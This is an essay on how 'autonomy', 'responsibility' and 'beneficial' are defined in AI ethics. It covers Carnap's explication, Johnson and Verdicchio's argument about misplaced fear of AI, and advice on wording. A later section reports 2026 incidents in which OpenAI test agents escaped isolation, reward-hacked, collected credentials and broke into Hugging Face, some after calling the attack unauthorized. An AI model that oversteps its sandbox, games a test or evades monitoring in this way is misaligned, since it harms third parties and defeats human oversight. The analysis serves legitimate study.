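# Defining "beneficial", "responsibility" and "autonomy" in AI ethics: loose usage and formal definitions

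## What "autonomy", "responsibility" and "beneficial" mean to different speakers

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, sell, use and regulate artificial intelligence systems. The field took "autonomy" from moral philosophy and medicine, and also from robotics. "Responsibility" came from law and everyday morals, and "beneficial" came from ordinary speech and, to a lesser extent, medical ethics. Engineers, companies, officials and journalists now apply these words to the same products, often with different meanings. They also define AI itself differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) surveyed AI researchers in two rounds, of 98 and 86 people, and compared their answers with the definitions in published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents tended to compare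 systems with human thinking and behaviour.

The sentence "The autonomous assistant acts responsibly and benefits older people" could appear in a company's press release or a newspaper. It might describe a device in the home of an older woman who lives alone. The device keeps track of her food and medicine, orders more from a supermarket and a pharmacy, and pays from her account. Her daughter set it up and receives its warnings. The company that sells it collects a monthly fee from the woman and a commission from the shops. Everyone involved could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the sentence is true, because "autonomous", "responsibly" and "benefits" are polysemous, which means that each has several related meanings.

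### Autonomy

In its weakest sense, "autonomous" can mean automated. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary that vehicle engineers use for driving systems, follows the Oxford English Dictionary in defining automation as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour. A timer that reorders milk every Friday would meet this definition. A stronger sense is operation without human intervention. If the assistant fills the basket and the woman presses "buy", the assistant has replaced some of her labour, but she has still intervened in every order.

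Engineers disagree about what "autonomous" means. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) lists "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving", "driverless", "connected" and "cooperative" among the terms that people use interchangeably. SAE International has stopped using "autonomous". It says robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but casual use then broadened it to mean simply "automated". The broader meaning can hide a system's dependence on others. SAE calls a vehicle cooperative, not autonomous, if it relies on outside parties for important functions. By that test the assistant is not autonomous either, since it can buy nothing without the pharmacy's stock list. SAE also notes that autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance, which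 even the most advanced driving systems lack because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Some state laws apply "autonomous" to roughly Level 3 and above on SAE's scale of 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. Other speakers reserve the word for Level 5 or use it for every level.

SHERPA's *Conceptual Clarity*, a recommendation from a European research project, urges policy bodies to replace "AI" with narrower terms where they can. It cites machine autonomy as an issue that people already understand well, thanks to the levels of autonomy in vehicles. SAE, which publishes the best-known of these levels, refuses to call them "levels of autonomy". By contrast, the British standards body keeps the word in its vocabulary for new kinds of aviation (BSI, 2024), and defines autonomy by a scale of human oversight and control.

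A stronger sense requires a system to choose its own goals. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, describe autonomy in AI as the absence of direct, real-time human intervention, but note that philosophers use the word to mean the ability to decide the goal of one's action. They borrow a three-level scale that Zeigler devised in 1990 for intelligent control systems. At the lowest level, a system achieves objectives that people set, as when the assistant reorders tablets once seven remain. At the middle level, it adapts to changes around it, as when one pharmacy runs out and it buys from another. At the highest level, it develops objectives of its own, but examples of this are hard to classify. Suppose the daughter set the assistant up to keep her mother healthy, and it stops buying salted butter. One observer will see a new objective and another only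 a step towards the old one, and the wording of the scale does not settle which is right. Some listeners go further and take the word "autonomy" to imply free will and self-interest. Krafft and colleagues report that this misreading worries Johnson and Verdicchio.

Philosophers apply "autonomy" mainly to persons. The Greek root means giving oneself the law, and personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern her own life by her own values. According to Adewumi and colleagues, Kant thought this law had to be moral, and that an autonomous agent acts on universal principles instead of desires. A woman who eats cake for breakfast because she craves it is not autonomous in this sense, even though nobody forced her. Under later, procedural accounts, she is autonomous if she acts on a desire that she wants to have, whatever its content. Substantive accounts also require her to hold the right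 values, and critics ask who decides which values are right. Relational accounts consider her choices in the context of her ties to other people.

In medical ethics, "autonomy" has a more practical meaning, which is a patient's right to decide about her own treatment, including whether to refuse it. If a patient stops taking a tablet because it makes her dizzy, a doctor who respects her autonomy explains the danger and accepts her decision. An AI assistant that keeps buying the tablets and reminding her to take them works against her autonomy, even though the machine itself counts as more autonomous the fewer people it consults.

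Both uses can appear under a single heading. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, combine six sets of AI principles into five. One of the five is autonomy, which they take from medical ethics, where it applies to people. In explaining it, they also discuss the autonomy of machines. They want human autonomy promoted, and machine autonomy restricted and kept reversible, so they propose that people keep the power to decide which decisions to hand over and to take them back. An engineer given only the instruction "promote autonomy" could fairly read it as a request to remove the "buy" button. Floridi and Cowls fear that the growth of machine autonomy may undermine human autonomy, but the two don't have to conflict. An assistant that shops without asking may let the woman stay in her own home, which may be what she values most, though it may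 also buy food she would never have chosen.

### Responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published the standard inventory of senses of "responsibility" in 1967. At about the same time, Joel Feinberg independently arrived at ten or eleven senses of "responsible". Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Feinberg could have cut his list to the four or five that Hart found philosophically useful. The word changes meaning from sentence to sentence, and English speakers barely notice. Hart illustrated this with a story, which Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints in full. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and the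 courts found him criminally and legally responsible.

In one hypothetical case, a pharmacy renames a woman's blood-pressure tablets in its stock list. The software that orders her medication finds no match, drops the tablets from the order and sends a warning to her daughter, who does not open it. After four days without tablets, the woman collapses and breaks her wrist.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The daughter agreed to receive the warnings, so reading them was her responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought about the outcome, which can be a person, a thing or an event. The new name in the stock list was responsible for the missed order in the same sense in which the captain blamed the storms. Causal responsibility need not involve fault. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack causes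 the accident but is not to blame for it. Liability responsibility falls on whoever must pay, or sometimes explain, when harm occurs. A court might order the company to compensate the woman, and under strict liability it could do so even if the company had done everything possible to make the product safe. Capacity responsibility is the psychological ability to reason and to understand and control one's conduct. If the woman had thrown away a full box of tablets while in advanced dementia, she would not have been responsible in this sense.

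Johnson treats blameworthiness as another sense that depends on these. A person is typically to blame when she had the capacity, did something she ought not to have done (such as neglecting a duty of her role), and thereby caused the harm. The daughter arguably meets all of these conditions, while the stock list meets only the causal one. The assistant also contributed to the harm and, loosely speaking, had a job to do, but whether any software has the relevant capacity is disputed. "The assistant was responsible" can therefore be true in the causal sense even if the assistant is not to blame.

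Arguments go wrong when a speaker switches between two senses of "responsible". Suppose someone argues that the assistant was responsible for the missed order, that whoever is responsible for a harm should answer for it, and that the company therefore need not. The first premise is true in the causal sense, but the second is plausible only in the sense of liability or blame. Gardner credits Hart and Feinberg with exposing such confusions in law and moral philosophy, and complains that later philosophers kept switching senses to suit their arguments.

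His own account treats what he calls basic responsibility as primary. This is the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. When someone knocks us over, we ask "Why did you do that?", and "the wind blew me" is a different kind of explanation from "I was frightened". The assistant's log, which shows that a search of the stock list found nothing, seems closer to the explanation about the wind. An assistant built on a language model could also produce a fluent justification, but we would then have to find out whether that text had anything to do with why the system dropped the item. In the press release, "acts responsibly" is most naturally read as praise for taking the duties of a role seriously. Some readers may instead take it as a promise that the company will pay, which is a different claim.

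### Benefit

"Benefits older people" is a claim about a group, from which we can infer little about any one member. Older customers may be better off on average while this woman is worse off, perhaps because the weekly walk to the shops was her only social contact. The reverse is also possible. The company benefits through its fee and commissions, so it can gain from a sale that may do nothing for the customer, such as a second brand of vitamins.

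The widest claims about whom AI should benefit cover humanity or more. The six documents that Floridi and Cowls compare all call for beneficial AI, but they differ on who or what should benefit. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil-society organisations, wants the technology to benefit "as many people as possible". A House of Lords committee writes of the common good and the benefit of humanity, and the engineers' association IEEE of human well-being. The Montreal Declaration extends well-being to all sentient creatures. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, includes future generations and the basic preconditions for life on the planet. An assistant that sends out a van for every carton of milk might meet the Partnership's standard but fail the European Group's.

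Floridi and Cowls gather these aims under beneficence, the ethical principle of doing good to others. They take it from the list that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics, which also includes autonomy, justice and non-maleficence (doing no harm). Floridi and Cowls warn that beneficence and non-maleficence are distinct, though they may look equivalent. An assistant that never leaves its box does no harm, but it doesn't do any good either. A repeat order of sleeping tablets might give the woman a month of good nights and one bad fall, and "beneficial" does not tell us how to weigh the good against the harm. Floridi and Cowls also find it unclear in the documents whether the duty to avoid harm falls on the people who develop AI or on the technology itself.

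### Formal definitions and explication

The press-release sentence has 48 possible readings, many of them sensible, because it combines three senses of machine autonomy, Hart's four senses of responsibility and four kinds of beneficiary (the user, her group, the seller, humanity). A formal definition fixes a single reading for each word. It names the variables, which are the facts or quantities that determine whether the word applies, and states conditions that give an answer for every combination of their values. Two readers who know those values then reach the same result without relying on intuition about the word. Mathematical notation helps but is not essential.

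If autonomy means operating without human intervention, one could call the assistant autonomous in a given month when nobody approved any of its orders that month. The variables are the orders and whether a person approved each one. This definition is unclear if the daughter approves a standing list of forty items on the first of the month and the assistant buys bread from it on the nineteenth. Careful readers could disagree about whether she approved the bread, so the definition needs another clause, for instance that an approval counts only if someone gives it after the software has drawn up that particular order and before it pays. The record of approvals is then enough to classify every month. The assistant counts as autonomous even in a month without orders, because there was nothing to approve, and the drafter can either accept or exclude this odd case.

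A definition can use numbered levels without being formal in this way. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the level of a driving feature, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even when it encounters a road it cannot handle. Two engineers who watched the same car for a year without knowing the manufacturer's intention might well assign it different levels.

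Many exact definitions could replace one loose word, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to choose among them. He called it "explication" to replace a vague concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum) that suits a stated purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes a preliminary step of picking out which use of the word to make more exact. For example, the logician Alfred Tarski defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend".

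Carnap judged the result by four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter, although Carnap permitted considerable differences.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept, within a clear framework of other concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept enters into many general statements, such as scientific laws or logical theorems.
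- Simplicity: the definition, and the laws that use it, are as simple as the other criteria allow.

Carnap's stock example is "fish", an everyday concept that once covered whales. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis* and which means roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept is less similar to the everyday one, but biologists can state far more generalisations about it. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, uses the example to question Carnap's insistence on greater exactness. *Piscis* may be just as vague at its boundary as "fish", and its advantage is where that boundary falls. Brun would therefore require only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old.

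Brun also turns the method into a procedure and tries it on Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. The first step is to state the task, which was to find a robust and easy way for mineralogists to identify minerals. The second is to set conditions that any replacement for "harder" must meet. For example, diamond should come out harder than most other minerals, and if one mineral is harder than another and that one is harder than a third, the first should be harder than the third. The next step is to define the new concept. Under Brun's definition, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. The last step is assessment, where Brun finds only minor trouble (some minerals resist scratching better on one face than on another). The approval test for the assistant would do worse at this step, because it counts the Friday milk timer as fully autonomous. That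 may suit a safety inspector who wants to know which purchases nobody checks, but it will not suit a roboticist.

An explication differs from a report of usage. A dictionary definition reports usage, so it is true or false according to how people speak. When everybody called whales fish, a definition of "fish" that excluded whales would have been false. A stipulation is a decision about how to use a word, so it can be useful or useless but not false. Explications usually contain a stipulation, which the similarity criterion ties to the concept being replaced.

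Choosing a measurable proxy differs from replacing a loose concept with a precise one, an explicatum. A company might count the months in which a customer does not cancel and treat the number as a sign that the assistant benefits her. "Benefit" keeps its old meaning, so one can still ask whether the number tracks it, since she may not know how to cancel. With an explicatum, that question no longer arises for the purpose in hand. A mineralogist who has adopted Mohs's concept of hardness does not wonder whether talc might really be harder than diamond, though one can still ask whether the concept was a good choice. If the company began to define benefit as retention, it would have to argue that the two are similar enough, which it did not need to do when retention was only an indicator.

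Carnap held that several explicata can be correct for different purposes. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept in this way "change[s] the subject" and leaves the original philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear when that imprecision is removed. Brun partly agrees with Strawson. Botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries but exclude strawberries, which is useful in botany but not in cooking, so the drafter has to say beforehand how far a definition may depart from ordinary usage to serve its purpose. Brun also accepts that explication is the wrong tool when the ordinary concept is itself the subject of enquiry, as it is for anyone who wants to know what the newspaper's readers understood by "responsibly".

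## The argument that loose talk of autonomy causes misplaced fear

A newspaper reader who reads about an "autonomous assistant" may picture a machine with a will of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, argue that this misunderstanding makes people afraid of AI, and afraid of the wrong thing. They hold AI researchers partly responsible for the public's confusion, because researchers choose the words they use to present their work.

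Their argument has six steps:

1. AI researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computation.
2. People who do not know how computers work take the word in its human sense, and imagine a machine with free will and interests of its own.
3. They infer that programming cannot control such a machine, which will behave unpredictably to serve its interests.
4. In fact, a machine's behaviour stays within limits that its designers set through its program and its hardware.
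5. People also decide whether to build the machine, where to use it and how to supervise it.
6. The public therefore fears the machine when it ought to worry about the people behind it.

Steps 1 to 3 explain how the fear arises, but confused reasoning can still lead to a true belief. The argument therefore needs steps 4 and 5 to show that the fear is misplaced.

Johnson and Verdicchio's companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, traces the fear to confusion about autonomy, the habit of leaving people out of accounts of AI, and a mistaken idea of how technology develops. Writers about the future make this last mistake when they jump to an end point, such as an AI far more intelligent than any human, without working through the steps that would lead there, many of which would require human decisions. The paper's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an AI secretly prepares an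 attack on humanity and then carries it out. It compares this scenario to a stock exchange where programs keep trading after everyone has lost interest in making money and no real companies stand behind the shares.

Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge that computationalism, the view that human mental processes are themselves computations, seriously complicates their argument. Some computer scientists accept this view, and if they are right, a computer could in principle have whatever autonomy people have. Johnson and Verdicchio consider the view neither proved nor refuted. They reply that, either way, a person would still have to decide to treat a computation as equivalent to human autonomy. This reply may settle how we ought to use the word "autonomy", but we learn little from it about what such a machine would do.

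### Autonomy at run time

Johnson and Verdicchio want to keep the word "autonomy" and define it. They first consider the simplest definition, operation without human intervention, and reject it because it would cover a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Nobody intervenes while the program runs, but its programmer fixed every step in advance, so there seems little point in calling it autonomous. The Friday milk timer, which passed the approval test in the previous section, raises the same problem.

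They then compare two software agents that buy shares in the best company available. Programmers have written the criteria for "best" into both agents, but two companies may tie. One agent messages its user and buys whichever company the user picks. The other breaks the tie without asking, for example by choosing the company that comes first in the alphabet, choosing the oldest, or generating a random number. Both purchases depend on market data that arrive while the agent is running, so neither is settled when the programmer writes the code. The agent that never asks is more autonomous because a human decision is not among the conditions that determine what it buys.

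Under the resulting definition, an artefact is autonomous if its course of action takes shape while its program is running, without human intervention and based on conditions in its environment. Autonomy comes in degrees. A garden waterer on a timer needs its owner to switch it off after heavy rain and start it by hand in a heatwave. One with a humidity sensor relieves the owner of both jobs, so it is more autonomous. A robot that travels round the neighbourhood, checks the soil in every garden and fetches water is more autonomous still. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is also autonomous, because its software works out each movement from what its sensors detect.

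By this definition, the home assistant acts autonomously when it finds that one pharmacy has run out of tablets and buys them from another. If it asks the daughter first, it is less autonomous. It needs no free will or goals of its own to be autonomous in this sense, which is what Johnson and Verdicchio want lay readers to understand. The definition is still fairly loose, because it combines independence from people, responsiveness to the surroundings and scope of action without a rule for weighing them against each other. We therefore cannot use it to decide whether an assistant that buys only bread but never asks is more autonomous than one that runs the whole household and asks once a week.

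### Unpredictability and its limits

Autonomous machines are hard to predict, and Johnson and Verdicchio explain this without supposing that the machines have a will. People delegate a task so that they can stop paying attention to it. They then do not know what input the machine is receiving, so they cannot work out what it will do. For example, the owner of a garden-watering robot who sees that it has left the garden can infer that it is in another garden, but not which one.

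A program can also be unpredictable because it uses random numbers. Suppose the share-trading agent breaks ties by generating a digit, buying from one company on 0 to 4 and from the other on 5 to 9. Ordinary software computes the digit from the computer's clock, so even the programmer cannot predict it without knowing exactly which millisecond the generator started. Some devices instead detect which way a photon goes at a half-mirror, which nobody can predict, even in principle. Programmers use randomness to search for solutions. In one Google experiment, robotic arms learned to open a door by adding small random changes to each movement and recording the changes that worked best.

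Johnson and Verdicchio see two limits to this unpredictability. Designers choose the sensors, which determine what can influence the machine. They also choose the actuators (the moving parts) and the operations that control them, which determine what the machine can do. People can't predict where a Roomba will be in ten minutes, but they can be confident that it will not fly or climb the wall. Someone who had read its code and found no operation for the square root of 2 could also be sure that it would never compute that number.

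Johnson and Verdicchio argue that learning does not remove these limits. A future Roomba might learn from its owner's complaints to leave Lego on the floor, but it would still be a vacuum cleaner. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot picked up racial slurs from users and repeated them until the company took it offline. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that only the content of its tweets was unpredictable, and that it did not learn new kinds of action, such as getting into internet banking services.

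Johnson and Verdicchio use the same reasoning against Steve Omohundro, who had described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. When someone tries to unplug it, it kills to protect itself, because its goal gives no weight to human life. It also turns to "breaking into computers and robbing banks" to get money for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio object that "self-protection" and "drive" describe people and animals, and that Omohundro treats the metaphor as literally true. Anything resembling them in a robot would come from instructions that people had supplied. They also ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" A machine built to move chess pieces doesn't need sensors that can locate a human body or an arm that can stab one, so if it has them, somebody installed them and the software to control them. They call it "nothing short of magic" to suppose that a machine could act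 without such equipment and commands.

The objection about equipment is stronger against the killing than against the computer break-ins. A robot needs a special arm to use a knife, but a program needs only a network connection to attack another computer, and a chess program that downloads recent games already has one.

### Sociotechnical blindness

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a computational artefact from an AI system. The artefact is the program and the hardware it runs on, including any sensors and moving parts. The system also includes the people who work with the artefact, their institutions and the meaning they give to what it does. They use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for looking only at the artefact and overlooking the people who design, deploy and run it.

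A military drone may select targets and fire according to its program, but people still decide to launch it, and they give it its first instructions, monitor it and recall it. Its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one. Even if programmers automate the recall, someone still decides to send out a drone that works that way. Similarly, a thermostat switches the furnace on, but someone installed it and set the temperature.

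In the case of the missed blood-pressure tablets, a newspaper might report that the assistant forgot the order. This describes only the artefact. A description of the system would also mention the pharmacy, the company that wrote the software and the daughter, so readers could consider whether any of them could have acted differently. Johnson and Verdicchio make the same point, and for that reason reject the claim that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

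They conclude that the good reasons to fear autonomous systems concern people: who decides what to build, who tests it, and whose interests it serves. The companion paper summarises this advice as "follow the humans".

### Proposals for better wording

Johnson and Verdicchio ask researchers to say whether they mean the artefact or the system, and to explain what kind of computation they mean by "autonomous". Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, goes further and would discard "agency" and "autonomy" because he considers them inaccurate, unnecessary and misleading. He argues that so-called autonomous systems depend on a stable environment and on people who program, tune, repair and refuel them. He would also restrict the word "action" to humans, because an action involves intention and meaning. In his view, a robotic arm in a factory only moves.

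Rehak accepts that experts will not give up all of their established vocabulary, and he sees no harm in their using it among themselves, only in technical terms reaching journalists and politicians without their technical meaning. For those audiences, he recommends terms as close as possible to what the machine technically does. He advises against technical terms whose everyday meaning implies much more ("memory", "recognition"), human verbs used as metaphors ("thinking", "deciding") and words that readers know from science fiction. He suggests replacing "learning" with "changing configuration", "decision" with "calculation" and "action" with "movement" or "response".

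Rehak's most practical example is Tesla's "autopilot". In 2018, a Tesla drove into a parked police car in California after its driver had switched the feature on and stopped watching the road. Rehak believes very few people would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". This is plausible, but he does not test it, and one crash cannot show what drivers would have done if the feature had had another name.

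Rehak's proposal would take away a short word for a real difference between the two share-trading agents, and that difference matters to anyone whose money they spend. A writer who gives up "autonomous" can still describe it by saying that one of them buys without asking. That phrase is longer but clearer, and SAE International's decision to drop "autonomous" from its own vocabulary shows that engineers can manage without the word. Avoiding "decide" and "act" is harder in a news report of any length.

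Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, address reporters directly. In the accompanying post, AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they explain that they drew the list from more than 50 articles in five publications. Four of the pitfalls bear on autonomy:

- A reporter describes an AI system as acting independently of human supervision, or implies that it soon will.
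- A reporter repeats terms from a company's publicity instead of explaining how the tool works.
- An article leaves out the human labour that builds the tool and keeps it running, so readers think that it works by itself.
- An article calls the tool an inscrutable black box, which draws attention away from the developers' design choices.

The Conversation (2026) published similar advice, including not making AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, and choosing verbs such as "process" and "calculate" over "imagine" and "create".

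Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the first pitfall with a sentence from the New York Times: "Artificial intelligence is starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading". Elsewhere they criticise the same newspaper for playing down the work of teachers, who had to develop and digitise the assignments before a grading product could mark them. A sentence that included this work might read "Some teachers use software to grade assignments that they have written and digitised". This version is more informative and removes only the suggestion that a machine is taking over.

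More recent headlines are harder to correct. In August 2026 TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reported on a break-in by software that OpenAI was testing. The headline "OpenAI tested hacking software with reduced safeguards, and it broke into another company" would identify who was responsible and avoid the word "rogue". The New York Times wrote of "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack", a phrase that Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* criticises for implying that the developers could have done little to stop it. An alternative without that implication is "OpenAI's software attacked another company during a test, though nobody had told it to".

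Software is still the subject of an active verb in both new versions, and a strict editor might want to remove that too. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would satisfy the editor, but it would falsely suggest that the company intended the attack. Rehak's "response" would not tell readers that an attack happened. A reporter who follows the rules too closely can therefore hide the most important fact of the story, that the software did something serious nobody had asked for.

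### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It tried to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

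METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another research group, covers an attack of several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to TechCentral.ie's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. For earlier events, the public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account.

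This was the best documented of several incidents. Homeland Security News Wire's list for the year also includes intrusions by OpenAI's agents into government sites, by Anthropic's Claude into four companies' systems, and by Google's Gemini into three companies' systems.

The incidents bear on the claim that a machine's behaviour stays within limits set by its designers, which can mean two things. It may mean that a machine cannot do what its hardware and software make impossible. That is true of every machine, including OpenAI's agents, but it is less reassuring the more actions a machine can take. A Roomba, with its wheels and brush, can take few. An agent that can write programs, run them and send messages over a network can do much of what a skilled person can do at a keyboard. It can also write operations its designers did not supply, such as one for calculating the square root of 2.

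If the claim instead means that a machine does only the kinds of thing its designers specified or foresaw, it would be reassuring, but the incidents show that it is false. OpenAI did not enable internet access in many of the training runs where its agents first obtained it. Johnson and Verdicchio anticipated that a command could enter a machine's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning", and they still traced its origin to a designer's choice. OpenAI's developers chose a training method and a task, but it does not follow that they chose, or even knew about, everything the agents had learned to do. Microsoft's chatbot, in the 2017 paper, was harmless in one respect because it never learned to get into other people's services. In 2026, agents found and used Hugging Face users' login credentials.

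Omohundro's chess robot also looks less absurd now. The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test, and they broke into another company's computers to look for the answers. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher score. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on those. Some left their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group, which resembles the hunt for resources that Omohundro predicted. NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* summarises computer scientist Justin Cappos's explanation that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

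The attack only partly matches Omohundro's story. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so they had the skill and some of the tools for a break-in, whereas his robot was supposed to play chess. Nobody died, and OpenAI attributes the attack to cheating and persistence. Its account does not support the part of the story in which the machine kills to avoid being unplugged. Johnson and Verdicchio were right to ask where the knife would come from, but they were too confident that software with a harmless goal would not look for harmful means. They also said that the behaviour Omohundro imagined would need a radically different kind of computing, but OpenAI's agents were neural networks running on digital computers, a kind of software that already existed in 2017.

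The incidents have also made some of the advice on wording outdated. Avoiding Kapoor and Narayanan's first pitfall would now prevent an accurate report of what happened at Hugging Face, because agents did act without human supervision. Rehak wrote that a system cannot, in principle, contemplate its actions and conclude that it should stop. But OpenAI quotes logs in which agents gave reasons for stopping, describing the attack as clearly unethical, and then took no further part, though it is debatable whether this was contemplation.

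### The reply that people made the choices

Critics of the news coverage attributed the incident entirely to human decisions. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. She adds that talk of the models' autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that science-fiction language distracts readers from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had seen months earlier.

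OpenAI's own report supplies much of the evidence for this reply. The company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it gives its customers, and it had not connected the tests to the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet, but OpenAI did not respond adequately. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Both findings come from the company at fault, and the second concerns a monitoring system that it had improved since the attack. Still, they show that different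 human choices would probably have made a large difference.

Other versions of the reply claim too much. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as Johnson and Verdicchio, but insists that the agents are still under their handlers' control even though the handlers have stopped paying attention. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The company probably had control in the sense that it could have prevented the attack, but it did not have control in the more usual sense of knowing what is happening and being able to steer it.

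Newport argues that no agent went rogue, because the test requires these systems to hack. But the test did not require them to hack Hugging Face. Homeland Security News Wire says that people who fail to specify software's limits should not be surprised when it tries everything. OpenAI had specified some limits, however inadequately, and one agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its log as "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead.

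Part of the disagreement is about what "rogue" means. If a rogue machine is one that adopts its own agenda, these agents were probably not rogue, since most of them were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, finds this defence deeply misleading. He points out that the machine in the classic thought experiments about dangerous AI also keeps the goal people gave it, and that the danger lies in how it pursues that goal. A reader who learns that the agents "didn't go rogue" may wrongly conclude that the danger described in those thought experiments did not occur.

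### Which steps survive

The argument's first step is that researchers use "autonomy" loosely and for several kinds of computation. This is correct, and SAE International's account of the word's history supports it. The second step is that lay readers take the word to imply free will and private interests. This is a psychological claim, and Johnson and Verdicchio give no survey or experiment to support it. Examples of the misreading are easy to find, and not only among lay people. Olson criticises Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers the technical side of AI, for writing that OpenAI's agents "felt" frustration and "sacrificed" themselves. But a few examples do not show how common the misreading is, or whether it makes anyone more afraid.

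The third step, from free will to a machine that programming cannot control, may describe how some people reason, but people can reach the same fear in other ways. OpenAI warns of a possible "real loss of control" and explains the incident by how it trained and tested its models, without appealing to free will. That explanation could worry someone who has never heard the word "autonomous".

The claim that people make the important decisions has become stronger, because a person could have changed every cause that the critics list, from the impossible tasks to the missing monitors. The claim that behaviour stays within designers' limits still holds, but only in the sense that offers little comfort. Johnson and Verdicchio's companion paper fits these two conclusions better than their main paper does. In it, they accept that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that people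 may be tempted to neglect the bounds because automation promises such large benefits.

The conclusion that the public fears the wrong thing therefore needs to change. The builders' decisions are worrying largely because of what the machine may then do, so people don't have to choose between worrying about the machine and worrying about its builders, as that conclusion assumes. Suppose the daughter replaces the home assistant, which could order only from two shops, with a general-purpose agent that has a web browser and the password to her mother's bank account. She tells it never to let the tablets run out. If every licensed pharmacy is out of stock, it might buy from an unlicensed seller, or move money out of savings to pay for a year's supply. Johnson and Verdicchio would rightly ask who gave it the password. But giving it the password was a bad decision partly because neither the daughter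 nor the company can list in advance what the agent might do with it.

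## The argument that vague terms serve the people who use them

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that loose terms have lasted because they bring researchers and companies attention and money, and make it hard to establish exactly what they are claiming. Johnson and Verdicchio, by contrast, treat loose talk of autonomy as a mistake that researchers could correct by choosing their words more carefully. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had already complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs hopeful names such as UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless name like G0034, and then see whether they could convince anyone that the program understood something. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni give much the same advice fifty years later.

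### How a word keeps two meanings

Polysemy is usually harmless, since people can communicate without having one precise sense in mind. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when a speaker conveys different senses to different audiences, or conveys two senses to one audience and can deny one of them. Strategic polysemy need not be dishonest. Puns depend on it, as do advertisements with a second meaning that only a minority of customers will notice.

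Their example of deniability comes from politics. George W. Bush used to cite the Dred Scott ruling, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, as a case the Supreme Court had decided wrongly. Opponents of abortion could hear a hint that he was willing to see the court overturn *Roe v. Wade*. But he had not mentioned abortion, and if anyone had challenged him, he could have said that he had only criticised a ruling that nobody now defends.

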